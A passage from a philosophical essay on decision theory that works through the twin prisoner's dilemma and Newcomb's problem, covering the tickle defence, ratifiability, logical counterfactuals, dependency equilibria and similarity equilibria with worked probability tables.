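MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It may be working out the negative of each sum, or it may be doing the same calculation as ours in a country where a minus sign means "positive". MacAskill thinks nothing in the machine itself determines which. Most accounts of computation also allow one system to run many algorithms at once, so part of the American economy might happen to match a player's procedure. A functional decision theorist would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

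The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes the abstract computation mathematicians study from the concrete computation in machines and brains. It is hard to say how the two are related. *Computational Implementation* (2016) proposes that a system implements a computation if it reliably conforms to the instructions. Requiring reliability should exclude a system that matches a procedure briefly by luck. But this requirement doesn't obviously favor either description of the foreign calculator, and both may be accurate.

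The objection is much weaker when the other player is an exact copy. The two brains go through matching states, so any interpretation that finds a certain procedure in the player's brain will find the same one in the copy's, and it would be unreasonable to interpret them differently. The problem is much more serious when the other player is built differently, because someone then has to decide which differences are only different ways of representing the same procedure.

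### If the procedure had given another output

A procedure that outputs "cooperate" on certain inputs does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 and 1048 must add up to 7336. But to see what is wrong with defecting, the player has to ask what would have happened if the same procedure had output "defect" on the same inputs. Questions about what would be true if a logical falsehood were true are called logical counterfactuals, and philosophers have no agreed way of answering them.

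Soares says that causal decision theorists go wrong by treating "I defect while my twin cooperates" as a possibility. But if the twins are deterministic, one of the two matching outcomes is impossible too. If their procedure outputs "cooperate", for example, they can't both defect. So a functional decision theorist can't dismiss outcomes where the twins choose differently just because they are impossible. She needs some reason to consider the impossible matching outcome and ignore the others.

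In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians assume impossible things, such as a largest prime number, but only to derive a contradiction. If anything follows from an impossible assumption, then assuming that the procedure had output "defect" implies that the copy would have both defected and cooperated. He adds that a player who makes this assumption while remaining certain of basic arithmetic will have beliefs that break the rules of probability, because arithmetic implies that the assumption is false. MacAskill calls functional decision theory a "promissory note" until someone explains how these counterfactuals work.

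The view's defenders admit this gap. Soares and Fallenstein say in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that there is not yet a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares have the player start from a diagram of what depends on what, but they have no general method for drawing one. They reply that mathematicians reason well about claims they haven't settled, even though either the claim or its negation must be impossible. Similarly, a player who is still deliberating doesn't yet know what her procedure will output. This is a fair answer, but it helps less once she has worked out that she will cooperate and wants to know why defecting would have been worse.

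Schwarz wonders why the player can't instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who defects in this problem". Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal, in which the player imagines using a different decision procedure. They found that she would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her had changed their predictions to match. The same difficulty arises with a copy. If the player holds fixed that the two are copies, then her copy would also have been the defecting kind if she had been. If she instead holds fixed how the copy is actually built, it would still have cooperated, and the two would not have been copies.

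Making the supposition possible therefore doesn't settle the dispute. A functional decision theorist holds the likeness fixed, while a causal decision theorist holds the copy's move fixed. Holding the likeness fixed seems natural, because the likeness is what makes the other player a copy. But it faces the same objection as the symmetry argument, that players who are in fact alike might not have stayed alike if one had chosen differently.

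## Whether a choice is still evidence to someone who knows their own reasons

How much an act reveals depends on what the observer already knows. A player's neighbours might learn a lot about her from seeing her cooperate, but she has been following her own thoughts and may learn little from it. The evidential case for cooperating requires *a*, the probability that the other player cooperates given that she does, to be higher than *b*, the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. If she already knows whatever makes the players alike, *a* and *b* may be equal before she chooses. Jeffrey's formula would then favour defecting, and the evidential and causal theories would agree.

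### The tickle defence

A medical example illustrates the idea. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously the hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. If so, smoking would be harmless, but it would be evidence that the smoker has the gene. Jeffrey assigns probabilities to this case in *Decision*, a later book chapter. A smoker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she has the bad version of the gene. Of smokers with the bad version, 90 percent carry on smoking and 20 percent get cancer. With the good version, 50 percent carry on and 1 percent get cancer. Among people with the same version, those who carry on get cancer no more often than those who quit.

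| What the smoker knows | Chance of cancer if she carries on | Chance of cancer if she quits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her gene | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| She has the bad version | 20% | 20% |
| She has the good version | 1% | 1% |

On Jeffrey's payoffs, quitting is ahead by 1.8 units while the smoker doesn't know which version of the gene she has. Once she knows, smoking is ahead by more than 4 units, even if she has the bad version. The gene *screens off* smoking from cancer, which means that if she knows her version, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer.

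A smoker can't see her genes, but if the gene works by producing a craving, she can feel the craving, and that already gives her the evidence that smoking would have given her. Philosophers call the craving a "tickle" and this argument the tickle defence of evidential decision theory.

A prisoner or a player in Newcomb's problem may feel no craving, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a rational person always has something just as informative, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He called this knowledge a "metatickle". *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets out the reasoning. Any hidden cause that makes a rational person choose an act has to work through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, her act gives her no further evidence about the hidden cause or anything else it produced.

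Suppose two players share an inclination that leads people to cooperate 90 percent of the time, and one of them notices it in herself. She now expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so she defects. A player who learns that she and her neighbour come from the more cooperative town is in the same position, and Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh reasoned in much the same way.

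Lewis agreed that a fully rational person who knows her own mind would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Huttegger answers that every decision theory idealises, and that working out what causes what can be just as hard as introspection. Neal blocks the defence by stipulating that nothing a participant knows, including an early leaning towards one box, should change how accurate she thinks the predictor is.

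The defence also has a gap, according to *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. Even after an act has stopped being evidence, Eells's deliberator may not end up with the right act unless that act is dominant. This gap doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant.

### What copies share beyond an inclination

A player who is 90 percent inclined to cooperate might still defect. Two people with the same inclination can choose differently because one remembers a story about a swindler, is hungry, or gets bored and stops thinking sooner. An exact copy remembers the same story and gets bored at the same moment, so a player who has noticed her inclination should still expect the copy to match her choice. She thinks the copy will cooperate with probability 0.9, but *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

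The deterministic twins in Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* are an example. However long a twin examines itself, its copy notices the same things and goes through the same remaining steps. The twin's choice therefore remains evidence about its copy's choice until the twin knows what it will do.

Jeffrey thought this last moment was what counted. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Jeffrey imagines a prisoner who has decided and therefore knows "nearly as much about his choice", meaning the other prisoner's, as he will know after acting. But near-certainty makes only the expected act uninformative. Suppose a player is 99.9 percent sure she will cooperate. Cooperating would tell her almost nothing new, but defecting against an exact copy would tell her that the copy is defecting too. So *b* is still 0, and cooperating is still worth 3 and defecting 1. The comparison fails only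 if she is completely certain, because calculating *b* would then require dividing by zero.

The tickle defence works much better when the other player is merely similar. Suppose two players share the 90 percent inclination, and the rest of their deliberation is the same with probability *s* and otherwise independent. Then *a* is 0.9 + 0.1*s* and *b* is 0.9 − 0.9*s*, and cooperating is better only if *s* is above about 0.49. People who grew up together may well share an inclination, but they have little reason to expect to have the same stray thoughts at the same moment. If what they share is something the player can notice in herself before choosing, she should defect by the evidential rule as well.

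### Slips

The case for cooperating with a copy depends on what the player would conclude if she found herself defecting. Suppose she and her copy have both settled on cooperating, but each has an independent 1 percent chance of pressing the wrong button. (Independent slips mean they are not quite exact copies.) If she defects, that is evidence that her own finger slipped but not that the copy's did, so *b* is 0.99, the same as *a*. Cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting 4.96, so the evidential rule favours defecting.

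The trouble is that if she defects because she has worked this out, it isn't a slip, and her copy has probably worked it out too. The figure of 0.99 is right only if she is sure that she would never defect on purpose. Let *q* be the probability that the deliberation they share ends in a decision to defect, and keep the 1 percent slips. Then

*b* = 0.0099 / (0.01 + 0.98*q*).

This is 0.99 when *q* is 0, 0.5 when *q* is 1 percent, and about 0.17 when *q* is 5 percent, while *a* barely changes. Cooperating becomes the better act once *q* is above roughly 1.03 percent, where a change of mind becomes slightly more likely than a slip as the explanation for her defecting. A player who is seriously considering defecting can hardly put *q* lower than that. So the slip example shows what Jeffrey's formula favours for someone whose mind is already made up, but not for someone who is still deliberating.

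### Ratifiability

Jeffrey built a test out of the difference between deciding on an act and performing it. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, he introduced it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, a system he had designed to do without causal concepts. An act is *ratifiable* if it is the best one to perform on the supposition that one has decided to perform it. More exactly, a decision to do A is ratifiable if

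V(do A | decided on A) ≥ V(do B | decided on A), for every alternative B.

If the slips are independent, the player can apply the test to both of her options. A copy that shares her decision acts on it 99 percent of the time.

| She has decided to | Chance that the copy cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.99 | 2.97 | 4.96 | No |
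| Defect | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.04 | Yes |

An evidential decision theorist who accepts the test will therefore defect, and her reasoning doesn't mention causes. The test works because the decision screens off the act. Once she knows what she has decided, pressing a button gives her no further evidence about her copy.

Bas van Fraassen found a case in which her act does tell her more than her decision. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it as a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the players' slips are correlated, although neither causes the other. In the extreme version, the copy slips exactly when she does. If she has decided to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and slipping into defection is worth 1, so cooperating is ratifiable. Defecting is not, because a player who had decided to defect would be glad to learn that her finger had slipped. Cooperating is still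 ratifiable with an imperfect correlation, provided the copy also slips in a little over half of the cases where she does.

She could not remove this link by reflecting on her beliefs and desires, since they don't cause her slips. The example also fits exact copies better than one with independent slips would, because two identical bodies with the same tremor, in identical cells, would press the wrong button together.

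*Common Causes and Decision Theory*, by Eells and Sober, gives a more general defence of the evidential theory. It requires the agent to believe that the direction of any slip between her decision and her act is random with respect to the outcome. Eells and Sober argue that someone who thought her act would match the other prisoner's whatever she decided would have no use for a theory of rational choice. Armendt replies that this is true only in the extreme case. That seems right, since a player who does what she decided 99 percent of the time still has a decision to make, even if her slips the other 1 percent of the time are correlated with her copy's.

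Ratifiability has other problems. The man fleeing Death has no ratifiable choice, since deciding on either city makes the other look safer. Armendt also denies that a rational choice has to be ratifiable, even when a ratifiable option exists. He discusses a problem with three options, in which a predictor has forecast only whether the agent will take C.

| Option | Predictor forecast C | Predictor did not forecast C |
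|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. But for someone who starts out more than 50 percent confident that the predictor forecast C, A has the highest causal expected value, and Armendt thinks she should take A. Jeffrey himself eventually gave up on the ratifiability test, writing that it "proved to break down in certain cases".

### Deliberating towards a decision

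Eells and Jeffrey assumed that the gap between *a* and *b* would close by the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms showed in the 1980s that a person following Jeffrey's formula may never close it. In his model, as Huttegger presents it, a player in Newcomb's problem gradually becomes more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better, and her act provides less evidence as she approaches certainty.

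The same happens in the slip example. A player who starts out undecided finds cooperating better, so *q*, the probability that she will decide to defect, falls until it reaches 1.03 percent, where the two acts are worth the same. If it fell further, defecting would look better and *q* would rise again. She therefore stays almost certain, but never fully certain, that she will cooperate. Skyrms says his own one-boxer is never free of "nagging Eellsian doubts". The player would end up certain of defecting only if she started out more than about 99.5 percent sure that she would decide to defect.

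Huttegger objects that a thoughtful person wouldn't stop examining herself just because two acts were tied. In his model, the gap between *a* and *b* keeps shrinking as long as she has more to learn about her own attitudes. A player who at first leans towards taking one box eventually takes both.

The model assumes that reflection can uncover everything that connects her act with the prediction. Huttegger grants that it sometimes can't, for instance if she believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. He says that such a person does not act "with integrity", because something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses influences what she does. But even if a player facing an exact copy acted with integrity, the gap could remain. Anything she discovers about her own beliefs and desires is also true of the copy's. As long as she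 is unsure what they will lead her to do, she is unsure about the copy in exactly the same way.

### One unknown probability

Sometimes two players have the same probability of cooperating but can still make different choices. Suppose each draws a ticket marked "cooperate" or "defect" from the same urn, makes the choice marked on it, and puts it back. Neither knows the proportion of "cooperate" tickets, and both consider every proportion from 0 to 1 equally likely. Jeffrey uses an urn like this to model Newcomb's problem. Copies of a language model are in a similar position when each samples its own answer.

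If the proportion is *x*, both players cooperate with probability *x*². Averaged over all values of *x*, that is 1/3. Each player on her own cooperates with probability 1/2, so

*a* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

One cooperates while the other defects with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/6. So

*b* = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

Her ticket is evidence about the urn, and therefore about the other player's ticket. How much this matters depends on the payoffs.

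| What the player knows | *a* | *b* | Standard payoffs | Lewis's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the proportion | 2/3 | 1/3 | Defect (2.33 against 2) | Cooperate ($666,667 against $334,333) |
| The proportion is one half | 1/2 | 1/2 | Defect (3 against 1.5) | Defect ($501,000 against $500,000) |

Once she knows the proportion, she can learn nothing more about the urn from her own ticket, and *a* equals *b* whatever the proportion is. Someone who had watched herself play hundreds of such games would be in nearly the same position. So the tickle defence succeeds here, although it depends more on a long record of her own behaviour than on a feeling.

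The result for the standard payoffs also depends on her treating every proportion as equally likely. If she instead thought the urn held either 95 percent "cooperate" tickets or 95 percent "defect" tickets, with even odds, *a* would be 0.905 and *b* would be 0.095, and cooperating would be worth about twice as much as defecting.

Jeffrey lets the player's opinion about the urn shift as she deliberates. As she becomes surer which way she will go, the gap between *a* and *b* shrinks. With Newcomb's payoffs, it falls to the critical value of 0.001 when she is about 99.9 percent sure of her own act, and after that Jeffrey's formula favours taking both boxes. He also considers an urn whose tickets are all alike, in which case the gap stays at 1 and taking one box is better "up to the very moment of decision". Jeffrey found it very hard to accept as a real possibility that the tickets are all alike,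 but this premise is part of the description of the exact-copy case.

Jeffrey himself concluded in *Decision* that Newcomb problems are not proper decision problems, because their descriptions contain too much information. Suppose a player is told that her partner will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.1 if she doesn't, and that she will cooperate with probability 0.9 if her partner does. These three numbers imply that she has exactly a 50 percent chance of cooperating. In an ordinary decision, the player knows how the world depends on her act, but the probability of the act is left for her to settle. Jeffrey applies this to Alma, a prisoner in Hofstadter's version of the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks her trouble is "ignorance of which allele is moving her" rather than indecision.

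This goes further than the tickle defence, because Jeffrey now says that Alma isn't really choosing, instead of saying that she should defect. But he also admits that people often deliberate to find out what they already want. If someone can discover their own leanings and still be making an ordinary choice, it is hard to see why Alma's choice should stop being one just because another prisoner has the same leanings.

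### Probabilities for one's own acts

All these calculations give the player a probability for what she is about to do, and some decision theorists think she can't have one while she is still deciding. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, calls this the "no probabilities for acts" principle, which he had defended in 1977. The philosopher Isaac Levi put it as "deliberation crowds out prediction". On Spohn's account, a player who has formed an intention can predict that she will carry it out, but that prediction comes from the intention, so it can't have helped her form it. Measuring the probability is also a problem, because people often explain probabilities in terms of the bets someone would accept, and a bet on her own act would give her a reason to perform it.

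James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, replied to Levi in 2002. He argued that beliefs about one's own decisions are unusual because they help make themselves true, but that people need them to decide anything deliberately. Huttegger sets the dispute aside and assumes that it makes sense to assign probabilities to one's own decisions.

If Levi is right, a player who is still deciding can't become steadily more confident that she will cooperate. That would undermine both Skyrms's objection and Huttegger's answer to it. It would also make *a* and *b* harder to define, because the usual formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the act. But a player could still have a firm opinion about what her copy will do if she cooperates, and treat that opinion as basic instead of calculating it. So banning probabilities for acts would change how the evidential case for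 cooperating is stated, but it wouldn't show that the case is mistaken.

### Spohn's causal case for taking one box

For decades, Spohn thought one should take both boxes. He still accepts causal decision theory, but he now thinks it favours taking one box. His argument starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and if she has it, she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't intend to at midnight.

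Spohn answers that she can make the decision before midnight, and that this decision causes both the scanner reading and the drinking. Since $10,000 is worth a few bad hours, ordinary causal reasoning tells her to decide to drink. He adds that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider at noon.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. Eells had supposed that some unknown factor separately causes the prediction and the player's decision. Her decision then has no effect on the prediction, and she should take both boxes. He supposes instead that the predictor responds to the decision itself, or to the settled commitment behind it. In that case, the decision helps put the million in the box.

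In the smoking story, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so there is no point in giving up smoking. In a variant where the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, a person has good reason to get rid of the desire.

Spohn keeps a version of his old principle by using two models. The fuller model includes the player's beliefs about her own decisions and acts. To choose, she uses a reduced model that leaves out those beliefs but keeps a trace of her decision's effect on the prediction.

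The weak point, Spohn admits, is that a player may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. He suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along without having thought about it, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they already held and come to a quite different one. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes in favor of taking one box, but uses a different causal model, which it presents as closer to Nozick's story.

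Spohn's argument is strongest when a player's decision comes early enough to cause both her own move and her copy's, as a resolution to cooperate would if she made it before the copying. But if she makes up her mind in her cell, her decision causes only her own move. The common cause of both moves is then what she was like before the copying. This is Eells's picture of the case, in which her decision has no effect on the other player.

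## How alike the other player must be, and in what respect

An exact copy is like the player in every way that could matter to the choice. Anyone else is like her in only some ways, so she has to know which similarities matter before she can estimate the matching probability.

### Likeness on the disputed step

Suppose Ann is about to play against Ben. They went to the same university, they want much the same things from life, and they gave the same answer to 98 of the 100 problems on a questionnaire about practical decisions. Each of these facts puts them in a different class of pairs, and pairs in one class may choose alike far more often than pairs in another. The estimated probability that Ann and Ben will choose alike therefore depends on which class we use, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. Picking the narrowest class doesn't help much, because it contains only Ann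 and Ben, and they have never played before.

The questionnaire can mislead even though it records actual choices. Suppose that evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice on 98 of the problems, such as whether to study for an exam, and that the other two are versions of Newcomb's problem. Ann took one box both times and Ben took both boxes. Ben may agree with Ann about the payoffs, the probabilities and how alike they are, but he defects because he doesn't think an expected match is a reason to cooperate. Only the two Newcomb problems test for that disagreement, and Ann and Ben answered both differently.

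If Ann knows this about Ben, she expects him to defect whatever she does. She would score 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects too, even though she is an evidential decision theorist. They make the same choice, but hers is no evidence about his. A monk and a stockbroker who both find Hofstadter's argument convincing, and who know this about each other, have a better basis for cooperating than Ann and Ben do.

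Usually Ann won't know what kind of reasoner she is facing. Suppose she thinks that, with probability *r*, the other player treats a match as a reason and will follow her reasoning to the end, and that otherwise he will defect. Then *a*, the probability that he cooperates if she does, is *r*, and *b*, the probability that he cooperates if she defects, is 0. Her expected payoff is 3*r* if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. So by Jeffrey's formula she should cooperate if *r* is above one third.

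Agreement on the disputed step makes a match likely, but the players may agree that a match is no reason to cooperate. Two causal decision theorists, for example, match because both defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes language models that reason this way about an opponent they take to be wholly similar. The paper's first prompt gave only a percentage of similarity, and the models interpreted "similarity" differently. Some took it to mean likeness of style or values, some the chance that the two answers were correlated, and some the chance that both players were drawing answers from the same distribution. These readings can support different choices. For instance, a player who already knows the shared distribution learns nothing about the other's draw from her own.

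Even near-certainty that both players will choose alike is not enough to justify cooperating. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses a case from the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel in which a player is, say, 99 percent sure that she will cooperate and, on independent grounds, 99 percent sure that the other will. The chance of a match is then 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98 percent. But the other is 99 percent likely to cooperate whichever choice she makes (*a* and *b* are both 0.99), so she should defect. Badici concludes that a good replica is someone whose reasoning resembles the player's, not just someone likely to make the same choice.

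The players also need similar estimates of how alike they are. Suppose Ann meets Cara, a fellow evidential decision theorist. Ann puts the matching probability at 0.9, but Cara puts it at 0.6, below the threshold of 5/7 for cooperating. Ann cooperates, Cara defects, and Ann scores 0. They have the same theory and payoffs, but Ann forgot that Cara's estimate would partly determine whether they matched.

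### Can two players be too alike?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks players who are sure they will choose alike are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. He was arguing against Lewis's claim that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem. As Badici presents the argument, a fellow prisoner can stand in for Newcomb's predictor only if the players are highly confident that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But a player with that much confidence can't take seriously the two outcomes in which their choices differ, and Bermúdez thinks a player in a real prisoner's dilemma must be able to take all four outcomes seriously.

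If he is right, a player facing an exact copy is choosing only between payoffs of 3 and 1. That would make cooperating easy to defend, but it would solve a different problem.

Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, holds that Bermúdez's argument is unsound and Lewis was right. Badici replies that Lewis never needed much confidence, because he allowed the partner to be a poor replica. With Lewis's sums of money, even a reliability barely above one half makes evidential reasoning and dominance conflict, and at that level all four outcomes are real possibilities.

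Badici's point about low reliability works for Lewis's payoffs but less well for others. In a version Badici gives, the opaque box holds $1,100 instead of $1 million and the transparent box still holds $1,000, so the required reliability is about 0.95. An evidential decision theorist would then cooperate only with a partner she was very sure of matching, and Bermúdez could fairly say that the unequal outcomes were nearly ruled out. With an exact copy they are ruled out completely, so Badici's point doesn't help there.

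A better reply for copies is that a payoff table lists what the players would get from each pair of moves, including pairs they are sure won't occur. Orthodox game theorists are sure that two rational players will both defect, so they think the other three outcomes won't occur, yet they still call the game a prisoner's dilemma. Bermúdez could answer that those players become certain only by reasoning about the table, whereas copies are certain of a match before they start. That is a real difference in what the players know, but it doesn't change the payoffs.

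Bermúdez also argues that Newcomb's problem isn't a game, because the predictor doesn't really choose and has no preferences among the outcomes. Badici answers that the predictor could have predicted otherwise and presumably prefers to be right.

### Expectations that fit together

Ann's trouble with Cara raises the question of whether both players can expect a match and both be right. Suppose each thinks that the other will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.1 if she doesn't. A single table of probabilities fits both sets of beliefs:

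| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| She defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The numbers are consistent, but they don't describe two players who follow Jeffrey's formula. Cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, yet each player in this table defects half the time.

Spohn proposed a way to rule out such tables long before he changed his mind about Newcomb's problem. He published it in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) and more briefly in *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007), where he writes that he had the idea 24 years earlier. Game theory usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given that the other's stays fixed. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. In a *dependency equilibrium*, as *Elliptic curves in game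 theory* (2025) explains, players instead maximise their expected payoff conditional on their own act. By Jeffrey's formula, every act that a player might perform must be at least as good as her alternatives.

With the standard payoffs, a table in which both players might do either thing passes this test if 3*a* = 1 + 4*b* for each of them. Here is one that does:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
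|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3/15 | 2/15 |
| She defects | 2/15 | 8/15 |

If one player cooperates, the other does so with probability 3/5. If one defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/5. Both acts have an expected payoff of 1.8, so neither player has a reason to deviate from the probabilities in the table.

Mutual cooperation with probability one is harder to handle, because *b* is undefined when defecting has probability zero. Spohn gets round this by taking a sequence of tables in which defecting has a small positive probability that shrinks towards zero. If the rare defections mostly happen together, defecting is worth about 1 and cooperating about 3, so mutual cooperation passes. More generally, it passes as long as *b* approaches a limit of one half or less. Mutual defection also passes if *a* approaches a limit of one third or less, which it does if the rare acts of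 cooperation are independent.

Two cooperators can therefore have consistent beliefs, and so can two defectors. There are also equilibria between these two cases. For any *a* between 1/3 and 1, setting *b* to (3*a* − 1)/4 gives one, and the scores range from 1 to 3. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a typical game's Nash equilibria are isolated points, while its dependency equilibria lie in a space of many dimensions. Spohn points out that mutual cooperation is the best dependency equilibrium for both players in the prisoner's dilemma. But choosing it for that reason repeats the disputed last step of the symmetry argument.

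Correlation alone isn't enough for the players to cooperate. Robert Aumann's older concept, correlated equilibrium, also lets their acts be linked. A mediator draws a pair of moves at random and tells each player only her own, and the arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying while the other obeys. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate always gains by disobeying, so the mediator can only tell both to defect. Spohn's concept allows cooperation because a player who considers a different act also changes her expectations about the other player.

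Spohn defends this in *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria* by separating acts from decisions. The definition of the game requires the players' acts to be causally independent, but he thinks their decisions need not be. A causal decision theorist can accept this for players whose decisions are causally linked, but will still ask what links the decisions of two people thinking in separate cells.

### Players in different positions

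Hofstadter's argument applies only when both players face the same payoffs. In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) call an act superrationally justifiable if no other act would give anyone a higher score, assuming everybody chooses the same act. With the standard payoffs, only cooperating qualifies. They then consider the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet.

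| Her score, his score | He goes to the boxing | He goes to the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the boxing | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| She goes to the ballet | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose a woman and a man are each choosing between boxing and ballet, and are bound to choose the same event. She wants it to be boxing and he wants it to be ballet. Neither choice is best for both, so superrationality doesn't determine which they should make. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if both choose boxing with the same probability, she wants that probability to be 1 and he wants it to be 0.

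Relabelling the options can restore the symmetry. Senci and Tohmé (2021), in *Similarity as an Extension of Symmetry and its Application to Superrationality*, count two players as similar if swapping their names and suitably relabelling their acts leaves the payoffs unchanged. In this game the new labels are "my favourite" and "the other's favourite". Two players who reason alike and choose the same label go to different places and score 0. The best policy they can share is to each toss a coin, which gives them an expected score of 0.75. Whether two people have made "the same choice" therefore depends on how one describes their options, and a player who expects a match needs to know which description it applies to.

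*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality without relying on symmetry or labels. Its method removes outcomes in rounds. Each round removes every outcome that gives a player less than she can guarantee herself, given the outcomes still left. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the first round removes the two outcomes in which someone scores 0. Cooperating then guarantees 3, so the second round removes mutual defection, which gives each player only 1, and leaves mutual cooperation.

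The same procedure works in this game of Fourny's, where the players' positions are quite different:

| Row player's score, column player's score | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: Top-Left, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Right. Among these, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only Top-Left remains. Both players do better there than at the Nash equilibrium, Bottom-Right, where they get 5 and 6.

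The row player could seemingly do better still by switching to Bottom, which scores 7 if the other stays with Left. Fourny rules this out by assuming that the players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, including worlds where somebody chooses differently. If the row player had chosen Bottom, the column player would have known it and would not have accepted 0. Critics of the symmetry argument reject this assumption, and Fourny does not prove it. He says his theory is neither evidential nor causal because he is making a claim about what would have happened, not treating an act as evidence.

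A game has at most one solution of this kind, and some games have none. Fourny tried about 12 million games with three options for each player and found a solution in about 9 million. When a solution exists, no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other.

A weaker assumption doesn't settle the prisoner's dilemma. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass suppose only that each player believes the others would still be rational if she chose differently, believes that they believe the same about her, and so on. They rule out an act only if its best score is lower than the worst score from some other act. Cooperating can score 3 and defecting can score as little as 1, so neither act rules out the other. Fourny proves in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (2017) that Hofstadter's solution is never ruled out this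 way, but in the prisoner's dilemma defecting isn't ruled out either.

### Likeness as a single number

Kundu and colleagues define a solution concept for players who are alike to some degree, though only in symmetric games. Suppose both players are expected to follow the same strategy, and each believes that if she switched to another, the other player would make the same switch with probability *k* and otherwise stay put. The original strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if neither player would gain by switching. When *k* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when *k* is 1, it is the best strategy for both to follow.

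With the standard payoffs, two players who both cooperate score 3 each. If one switches to defecting, she scores 1 if the other switches too, which has probability *k*, and 5 if not. She therefore expects 5 − 4*k*, which is no better than 3 if *k* is at least 1/2. Two players who both defect score 1 each. If one switches to cooperating, she scores 3 if the other switches too and 0 if not, so she expects 3*k*, which is no better than 1 if *k* is at most 1/3. When *k* is between 1/3 and 1/2, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is stable, because a player in either position would gain by switching.

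These limits apply to players who only consider switching completely. The definition also covers partial switches, such as starting to cooperate one time in a hundred, and these make both positions less stable. Mutual defection then survives only up to a *k* of 1/4. To see why, suppose two defectors might each start cooperating occasionally, with independent dice. When her own die tells her to cooperate, she usually loses 1 point. When his does, she usually gains 4, because she is probably defecting at the time. The gain outweighs the loss once *k* is above 1/4. Mutual cooperation is stable against partial switches only from 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the equilibrium is for each player to cooperate with probability

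(4*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*).

When *k* is 1/2, each player cooperates two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of about 2.56. With the payoffs Kundu and colleagues mainly use (3, 2, 1 and 0), all four limits are 1/2.

Even the limit of 2/3 is lower than the evidential threshold of 5/7. The calculations make different assumptions about a player who doesn't match. Suppose the other's choice follows the player's with probability *k*, and she compares cooperating outright with defecting outright. How large *k* must be depends on what he does otherwise:

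| If his choice doesn't follow hers, he | She should cooperate if *k* is above |
|---|---|
| defects | 1/3 |
| tosses a coin | 3/7 |
| cooperates | 1/2 |
| does the opposite of what she does | 5/7 |

The figure of 5/7 is based on the assumption that a partner who doesn't match her choice does the opposite. He exploits her when she cooperates and lets her exploit him when she defects, which is the worst combination for the evidential case. In a similarity equilibrium, a partner who doesn't match her keeps doing what both players were expected to do. Someone like Ben, who defects for his own reasons, belongs in the top row.

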